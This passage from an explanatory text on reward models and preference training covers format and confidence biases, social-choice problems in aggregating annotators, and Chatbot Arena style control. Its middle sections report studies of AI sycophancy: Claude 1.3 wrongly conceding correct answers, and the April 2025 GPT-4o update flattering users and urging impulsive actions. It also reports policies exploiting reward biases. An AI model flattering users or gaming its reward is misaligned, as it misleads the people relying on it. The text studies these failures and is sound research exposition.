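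For human voters this is only a correlation, since the answers with lists may also have been better. For automatic judges, the researchers tested the effect directly by removing a format from answers that contained it and having the judges compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 86.75% of the time. FsfairX, a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula, preferred bold type 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each version about 50% of the time.

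They also measured how little data it takes to create such a bias. They removed the formatted answers from a dataset that GPT-4 had labeled, then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version always labeled as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of an answer.

| Biased pairs added | Bold type | Lists |
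|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset has around 70,000 pairs, so 0.14% is only about a hundred. So few pairs can have such an effect because the researchers had first removed the lists from the data. The added pairs were then the only evidence about lists, and all of them favored lists. Real data contain some pairs in which the list loses, so a hundred biased pairs would probably do less damage there.

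Training the policy then amplified the bias. Llama-3-8B-it already used a lot of bold type and lists, and DPO increased both, even with the reward model trained without biased pairs. Methods that keep sampling new answers from the policy amplified the bias more. With a different starting model, a first round of such training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. The policy can learn to add a list much faster than it can learn to give better advice, so training it with a reward that favors both will mostly increase its use of lists.

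One remedy was to delete every pair that contained bold type or a list, but this discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse in every category of RewardBench. A better remedy gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and trained their sum to predict the preferences. A penalty discouraged the quality output from correlating with the amount of formatting, so the method works only for formats that researchers choose to count. It reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while the RewardBench results stayed about the same or improved.

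The way people ask for a judgment may also affect format bias. In UltraFeedback, the dataset with the weakest format bias, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately before the scores were combined. Zhang and colleagues think the separate ratings may explain the weaker bias, but they didn't test this.

Newer reward models resist style much better on RM-Bench. That doesn't mean the policies trained on them write more plainly.

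### Confident wording

Annotators can easily see whether an answer contains a list, but they have to check whether its facts are correct. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone affects this checking. They had five language models answer the same kinds of request under different hidden instructions, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of them to estimate the true error rate. The table excludes refusals.

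| Tone | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers, who had been told to use Wikipedia or Google, found the fewest there. The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The crowdworkers' error rates come from many more answers and fell by more than two thirds from the cautious tone to the assertive one, with no sign that the answers were becoming more accurate.

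Crowdworkers also seemed to judge errors partly by their general impression of the answer. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, they marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although its facts were no worse.

A reward model is trained on which answers people preferred, not on these error counts. Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores, which had a correlation of 0.68 with a separate group's ratings of assertiveness. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did. This is a reason to expect a trained model to sound surer than it should, but the causation could also run the other way, since a good answer may seem more confident to people.

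Hosking and colleagues offer only what they call preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes a model sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on a large set of human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Cohere had also used preference scores for fine-tuning. A clean test would start from one base model and vary only the training.

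Llama 2 also changed its tone more dramatically on request. When asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal and advised against trying. But it called sloe gin "a classic, delicious, and versatile drink" and began a recipe when told to sound authoritative.

Preference training doesn't always make a model sound more confident. InstructGPT's hedging probably came from an instruction to labelers to reward humility. Instructions can therefore shift the tone, but an instruction to reward humility is easier to follow than one to reward accuracy.

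### Sameness

A language model that can produce hundreds of jokes about coffee may keep repeating the same one. This is partly because the training objective concentrates probability on high-scoring answers. The work behind Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 prompting method, adds another cause, typicality bias in the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this bias as annotators' tendency to prefer familiar, typical text to novel alternatives.

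The formula for the best policy shows how much a weak bias of this kind could change a model's output. Suppose that when two jokes are equally good, one that is twice as probable under the reference model wins 51.7% of comparisons. If utility rises linearly with the logarithm of a joke's probability and the KL penalty is 0.1, the best policy gives equally good jokes probabilities proportional to the squares of their original ones. Three such jokes that started at 60%, 30% and 10% end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. If the more probable joke wins 59% of comparisons instead, the first joke's share rises to 99%.

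Verbalized Sampling needs no retraining. For example, the user asks the model for five jokes with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The method relies on the model still being able to describe a range of jokes that it no longer produces when asked for only one.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an extreme example of this gap. On prompts that called for every option to be equally likely, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some prompts the model favored one option by odds of over a million to one, which the available randomness settings could not correct. The paper traces the collapse to instruction training. Such training usually includes imitation of written answers as well as preference data, so the result doesn't show that rankings are to blame, let alone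 typicality bias. Sameness is still present in 2026, but its cause is less settled than the cause of length.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, above all by agreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

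To look for the cause, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict the annotators' choices from those features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

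Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features most predictive of which answer annotators preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness. GPT-4 labeled the features and the study was observational, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The reward model behind Claude 2 showed a similar mixture. The researchers wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made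 these cases deliberately difficult by picking each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 samples.

Some forms of sycophancy, such as biased feedback, grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. With best-of-$n$ sampling, stronger selection made two other forms less common, but the same reward model selected less sycophantic responses when a request for truthfulness was added to the conversation. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that training would have removed it if the reward model had strongly penalized it. The annotators' judgments therefore seem to be one cause among several, and they probably did as much harm by failing to remove sycophancy as by creating it.

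Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tracked sycophancy across 13 versions of open models from five families and found two kinds with different origins. One kind, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text and present in every model with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The problem remained three years after the first study, and the new evidence points to the later stages of training. Those stages include supervised fine-tuning, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of training on preferences.

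All these experiments count changed answers or altered feedback. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive it. A user may take an apology as flattery, good manners or a sign that the first answer was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how this can happen in a product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

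OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes a passage in which OpenAI blames too much focus on "short-term feedback" and describes the resulting answers as overly supportive but disingenuous. According to the copy of the explanation on Longterm Wiki, the company promised to change its training and system prompts, build more guardrails for honesty and let more users test models before release.

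OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. It gave more detail and described a more serious problem. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

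That is the company's early assessment. Its account doesn't describe an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Those ratings grade single answers rather than pairs, so this was not a failure of a Bradley–Terry model. But it fits the same pattern, in which a modest preference for agreeable answers gains weight in the reward and the policy learns to exploit it.

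OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. These are measures of approval, so a model that has learned to win approval will score well on them because of that fault. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

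OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems of personality, honesty and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some models, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These measures mostly improve the chance of catching a bad model. In its second account, OpenAI says less about how it would change the reward itself.

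### Separating style from content in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry strength for each one to its visitors' votes. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, came near the top. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, few people would have expected this from a ranking of peak ability. In the sampled battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the article describes, GPT-4o-mini tended to use lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

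The site's operators responded with a method called style control, which they introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds terms for length and for Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. In general form, the model becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\bigl(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top (z_A - z_B)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is a language model's strength, $z$ holds the measured style of its answer in this battle, and $\gamma$ holds the value of each style feature to voters. The fit estimates the strengths and the style values together, then ranks the models by $\beta$ alone.

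Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41. If A's answers are usually longer and the fit attributes 0.25 of the gap to length, the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. The fit can separate the effect of length from the strength of the model because the same language model writes longer answers in some battles than in others, and because all the models share the same $\gamma$. If a model formatted every answer the same way, its correction would depend entirely on battles between other models.

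LMSYS reports that controlling for style changed the ranking and that style has a strong effect on it. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result without voters, by ranking models with a reward model they had corrected for bold type and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first, and Llama 3 70B fell three places to fifth. Formatting probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4o-mini's success. Refusals are differences in content, so style control doesn't remove their effect from the estimated strengths of the models.

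In April 2025, an "experimental chat version" of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in the Arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it fell to fifth with style control. The Arena's operators then published more than 2,000 of its battles and changed their policies. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". As Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, the rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

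The version that the public could download ranked far lower when the Arena added it. TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place on April 11. Ranks are a crude measure, because many models can be only a few points apart. But style control lowered the experimental version by three places, and the released version was about 30 places below it. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of what Meta gained by tuning for votes. The rest could be a friendlier tone, better conversation or something else that the style terms don't measure.

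The operators later extended the method to tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observes that recent models seem more emotionally expressive and adds emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better.

The terms for length and formatting can also absorb the effects of content. If strong models write longer answers because they include a step that others leave out, the length term captures some of the value of that step, and correcting for length makes those models' estimated strength too low. An experiment could avoid this by rewriting each answer at several lengths with the same content, but some content can't be conveyed in fewer words.

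Even if a correction were perfect, someone would still have to choose what to correct for. Numbered steps help a person following a recipe but would be out of place in a letter of condolence, and a correction that assigns lists a single value treats both cases alike. A person choosing a model to write instructions may reasonably want formatting to count, but would want it removed when comparing two models' knowledge of chemistry. LMSYS presents the effects of style and content separately so readers can see both, but a developer who trains on a corrected score has to make that choice for every user.

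## Whose preferences the score represents when annotators disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, however many people judged it. When those people want different things, the score is a compromise, and how much each person's preferences affect it depends on how the developers collected the comparisons and fitted the model to them. Social choice theory, which studies rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision, helps to work out how much influence each person has.

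### How a third answer can change the winner

Suppose that 55% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake. If the developers collect only comparisons between A and B, A wins 55% of them and its fitted score is higher than B's by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$.

If they add C and compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a score of 0.53, A a score of 0 and C a score of −0.99. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but B now has the highest score. If the reference model produced A and B equally often, a policy trained with a KL penalty of 0.1 would produce B about 200 times as often as A.

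| Result | Observed | Predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 37% |
| A beats C | 55% | 73% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

A beats B, and B always beats C, so scores that fit those two results would predict that A beats C almost every time. But 45% of annotators prefer C to A, so no three scores can fit all three results. The best fit misses each pair's preference rate by 18 percentage points.

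B ranks first because it always beats C. An answer's Borda score is the share of its comparisons with the other answers that it wins, and it is named after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same order. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it has 1.45 wins out of a possible 2, compared with 1.10 for A and 0.45 for C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for every answer. Its main step is that the best fit reproduces each answer's total wins, apart from a small correction if the developers penalize large scores. In the example, B's predicted win rates of 63% against A and 82% against C add up to 1.45, its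 observed total. A higher score means more predicted wins against the same rivals, so the answer with the most wins must have the highest score.

The condition on sampling matters because a developer can change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. If annotators saw the pair A and B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score. Real datasets meet the conditions only loosely, because annotators usually compare each answer once and a network computes the scores from shared features. The Borda order therefore indicates what a reward model will tend to favor, but individual scores may depart from it.

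This dependence on C is separate from Luce's independence condition, which concerns the odds with which people choose from sets of different sizes. Here annotators see only pairs, and each person's choice between A and B is the same with or without C. The change comes from how the fit combines their judgments. Voting theorists have their own requirement called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Borda's rule violates. Under this requirement, a group's choice between two options may depend only on how individuals order those two.

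B may be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. Someone who thinks the majority should decide will prefer A, and someone who wants an answer that most people can accept may prefer B. It is harder to defend letting the choice depend on whether the dataset includes C, which nobody ranks first.

Borda's rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 55% who favor A claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, leaving A in first place with 1.10. An organized group could change the winner this way, but one annotator judging a few random pairs has little chance of doing so.

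### When a minority cares more

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of the users who give feedback come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose these wealthier students are 80% of users and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while each of the others gains 20. Including the information would raise average utility by 3.2. But leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

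Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the order of the scores does match the order of average utility when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, provided the distribution is not too unusual. Ordinary slips might meet these conditions. Disagreement over the Pell Grant information doesn't, because that information divides users far more than most other content would. The researchers also see a danger in giving full weight to the intensity of preferences, since this could end up serving whoever has the most extreme ones.

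No other way of fitting the comparisons can fully solve the problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited data, any method's estimate of the average utilities can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, an annotator with a utility gap of 7 between the answers already chooses their preferred one 99.9% of the time. Doubling that gap to 14 would change the two annotators' average gap by 3.5 but barely change the pooled win rate.

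Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility people could lose as a result. They assume that each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. A higher $\beta$ means less noise. At $\beta = 5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one in 0.7% of comparisons. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

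$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 2.53 when $\beta$ is 5, so the best possible guarantee is about 40% of the achievable average.

A population like the one in their proof shows why. Suppose one special answer has a utility of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the other 80%. Every other answer has a utility of 0 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The special answer wins 99.3% of the first group's comparisons and 38% of the second group's, which averages to 50% across all users. The other answers also split evenly against one another, so no method can tell from the pooled data which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

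If each user gave several comparisons, an elaborate method might detect that the same people keep choosing the special answer. The lower limit then applies only to methods that rarely or never choose an answer that loses a majority vote to every other answer. These include the standard method and Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against any other policy. The table gives the worst-case distortion at $\beta = 5$ with unlimited data.

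| Method | No limit on how far the policy moves | Policy must stay close to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Reward model or DPO | More than 2.53, at most 6.42 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

The exponential result comes from a case in which the answers that annotators compare differ greatly from those the reference model produces. One of the three answers appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the reference model almost never gives it. The fit is accurate for that answer but puts the other two in the wrong order, and the policy then has to choose between them. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the standard method can be when the compared answers come from the reference model. They show that its distortion has no upper limit if the developers don't draw the two answers in a pair independently.

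All these figures are worst cases for a single prompt, so they don't predict what a typical user loses. They also depend on the assumptions that utilities are comparable between people and that higher average utility is better. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a varied group.

### When everyone agrees and the score does not

When each answer's score is unrestricted, the fit at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers D to C, then D wins more comparisons and gets the higher score. This can fail when the score has to be computed from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, as in the last layer of a reward model. It proves that the Bradley–Terry fit and a wide class of similar fitting methods can reverse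 a unanimous preference.

For example, suppose 70% of annotators like detail and 30% dislike it, while everyone likes a little warmth. The first group ranks the answers below in the order A, B, D, C, and the second ranks them in the order D, C, B, A.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.01 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0.68 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

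If the developers collect all six pairs equally often, the best fit values a unit of detail at 0.10 and a unit of warmth at −0.23. The annotators split 70–30 in favor of A over B, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, but A's one extra unit of detail adds only 0.10. B is warmer, so the fit widens the gap by penalizing warmth. As a result, D scores below C, even though every annotator prefers D.

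Ge and colleagues also proved that the fit can contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some choice of weights would produce that ranking. They constructed a different rule that avoids both failures. Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can also avoid them, according to Dong, Yu and Poupart's *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). These theorems don't show how often real reward models reverse a unanimous preference. Developers usually train the whole network, which can learn new features that separate C from D correctly.

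Richer features can't remove a conflict between annotators. Dong and colleagues compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true win rate for every pair of answers. They divide the difference into an embedding loss, which comes from features that treat different answers as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from win rates that no single set of scores can match.

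In their example, the first of three answers beats the second in two thirds of comparisons, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. If the features are too coarse to distinguish the first answer from the third, the model must give both the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split between them. Finer features can distinguish all three answers, but no set of scores fits all three win rates. Each win rate requires a score gap of $\ln 2$, so the three gaps around the cycle would add up to $3\ln 2$, or about 2.08, but they must add up to zero for any set of scores.

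Under a mild assumption, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as the features become finer, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. Dong and colleagues call this a tradeoff between representation and rationalizability. They proved a similar result for DPO and showed that training the features and scores together may not find the best balance. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size.

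A smaller reward model wouldn't necessarily resolve disagreement better. In the circular example, the best score under either set of features gives all three answers the same value, so the total loss is identical and only its label changes. A flexible score function can always ignore extra features, so finer features alone can't raise the lowest achievable loss. The higher total losses in the experiments probably come from limited data or restrictions on the scores. When a reward model fits its comparisons badly, a larger network will help only if the cause is missing features.

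### How much people differ

Most preference datasets can't show whether a disagreement reflects different values, because they don't record who made each judgment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples matched to the UK and US censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. Far fewer people supplied most of the comparisons for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant.

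Participants filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good response. The researchers told the models to keep to 50 words or fewer so that length would not distort the ratings.

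The survey shows wide agreement on the importance of some qualities and very little on others. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26 and a nearly bell-shaped spread. With that spread, about a third of ratings would fall below 43 and another third above 65. An average score would therefore describe participants' views on factuality, fluency and helpfulness fairly well, but on reflecting their own values it would give a middle position that many of them don't hold.

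People also chose different topics to discuss with the models. Their choices had some statistically significant links with age, gender, region, ethnicity and religion, but people of varied backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic. Demographic groups may therefore be a poor substitute for information about individuals, although this test covered the topics people chose, not the answers they preferred.

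PRISM can't measure how much people disagree worldwide or in ordinary use. Its participants all spoke English, and the sample leans towards people who are white, Western and educated, which probably hides some differences. But the researchers also asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree, and people would presumably disagree less about ordinary requests such as fixing a spreadsheet.

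### The case for a single score

A single score has advantages. Developers have only one reward model to fit and check, and they don't need to know anything about the annotators. Pooling many people's judgments also helps reduce errors on questions with a right answer.

Annotators often disagree for reasons other than differing values. On OpenAI's summarization project, researchers settled most of their disagreements about easy comparisons through discussion, so many of those disagreements were probably oversights. Unclear or conflicting instructions can also make annotators look divided. InstructGPT's instructions could have this effect because they set opposite priorities for training and evaluation.

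In such cases, clearer instructions or a second reader would help more than a voting rule. Before changing the method, a developer can have several people judge the same pairs, ask them for reasons, and see which disagreements remain. A single score seems reasonable where people then agree. It is much harder to justify for requests such as advice on a family dispute, where two careful readers may still want different answers.

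### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning replaces the score with a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff depends on how often people would prefer its answer. The goal of training is a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time against any other policy.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without a limit on how far the policy moves, this amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The rule assigns each answer a probability so that an answer drawn from these probabilities wins at least half the time against any alternative. If one answer beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 1. In the opening example that answer is A, whether or not C is in the data. If three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin,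 each gets a probability of one third.

The researchers tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and 2,048 synthetic comparisons between red, blue and green as a favorite color. The simulated population was split 60–40, with the same structure as in the opening example. With only red and blue, the model learned to answer blue, the majority's favorite, under both standard training and a form of Nash learning. After the researchers added green, the model switched to red almost every time under standard training but stayed with blue under Nash learning. With circular preferences, standard training led the model to settle on one arbitrary color, while Nash learning led it to give each color about a third of the time.

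The experiment confirms the theory for one prompt with three one-word answers and no human judgments. It doesn't show that people would like the resulting model better on ordinary requests. Nash learning also needs reliable win rates between pairs of answers, and it doesn't give each answer its own score for the developer to inspect.

Nash learning's treatment of minorities may be the larger problem. In the color experiment, 40% of the population got their least favorite color almost every time. A 51–49 split would have the same effect, which is another way to reach the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe. Nash learning protects the majority's choice from irrelevant third options, but it doesn't divide the output between groups.

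### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Near-duplicate answers can distort scores even when annotators see only pairs. Suppose 70% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A. Adding up the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each of the others gives A 1.40 and B 1.30. If the dataset contains a second copy of C, the totals become 2.10 for A and 2.30 for B, so B takes the lead even though the copy adds no information about anyone's preferences.

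Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving each answer a weight. They represent every possible answer as a point in a space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Two near-duplicates split roughly the weight that one would have alone, and the researchers proved that adding a sufficiently close copy hardly changes the scores.

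In a test of the method, GPT-4o-mini wrote answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. Adding near-duplicate answers changed the topic with the highest standard score from romance to art, but the weighted scores stayed about the same.

This test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is. The method also depends on how a developer measures similarity and defines the space of possible answers. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together in that space even though people would judge them very differently. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that everyone's utility changes gradually between nearby answers.

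### Scores with a spread

A reward model can also estimate how divided people are. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a distribution of utilities. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or aims, affects how people judge the answer.

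The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which favor helpful responses and half harmless ones, without telling the model which were which. In the version with a mean and a variance, the text explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected two different standards in the comparisons.

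The spread can also make training more cautious. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. The cautious version scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of the average.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
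|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed set of values, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of values, both, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution cut the failures by almost half compared with the standard model but lowered accuracy by 2 points. The test covered the reward model's preferences, not a trained policy's behavior. In addition, the conflict in the data came from two sets of instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about people with different values.

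Scores for information about the Pell Grant vary widely because most users mildly dislike it and a few need it badly. Judging it cautiously, by the bottom of the distribution, could harm those few because it would count only the others' annoyance. It is safer to use the spread to identify answers that developers should examine, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend.

### Scores for groups and individuals

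Developers could instead fit several scores. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that sort users into clusters with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each cluster, and train one policy to do as well as possible for the cluster it serves worst. Other methods infer a few hidden traits of each user from their past choices and adjust the score to match. With personal scores, everyone in the opening example would get their first choice, which is A for 55% of users and B for the other 45%.

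These methods need several judgments from each person and a record of who made them. Single anonymous comparisons aren't enough, as the example of the population with one special answer shows. PRISM links each judgment to the person who made it, but a new user has no history, so any prediction of their preferences is a guess until they answer some questions. Keeping such profiles also raises privacy questions.

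Members of a cluster can also disagree, so clustering brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. A rule that protects the worst-served cluster also depends on where the developers draw the boundaries, and a very small cluster with unusual tastes could determine what everyone gets. Personal scores avoid these problems but could make sycophancy worse. If a user tends to choose answers that agree with them, a score fitted to those choices will reward agreement more strongly than a pooled score would.

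### Offering several answers

A single model can serve people with different preferences if it gives them a choice of answers. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider a model that offers $k$ answers and a user who picks the best. They ask how often a randomly chosen user would like at least one of the $k$ answers as much as any rival model's single answer. The best possible guarantee is $k/(k+1)$, which is 50% for one answer, 67% for two, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

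If the rival draws its answer from the same distribution as the model, each of the $k+1$ answers is equally likely to be the user's favorite, so the model wins $k$ times in $k+1$. Cai and Zheng proved that, for every $k$, some distribution guarantees the model at least this win rate against any rival. A model that meets the guarantee with four answers can't leave out any answer that more than 20% of people like best.

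Taking more samples from a policy trained by Nash learning doesn't achieve this. In the opening example that policy always gives A, so a second sample doesn't help the 45% who prefer B. Cai and Zheng proved that in the worst case the guarantee stays barely above 50%, however many samples the user sees. Their alternative trains the policy in a game with $k+1$ players, where an answer has to beat all the others at once. This rewards the policy for satisfying people who are dissatisfied with the other answers.

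The guarantee is mathematical and assumes that people can rank every answer, or that they choose among answers according to the Plackett–Luce model with their own utilities. It requires a different policy for each value of $k$, and the returns diminish, since going from four answers to nine adds only 10 percentage points. Users also have to read all the answers and recognize the best one, which is hard when they are asking because they don't know. Cai and Zheng suggest that the provider could predict which answer a user would pick with a small model, but this again requires information about that user's preferences.

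## What a choice between outputs shows about what people want

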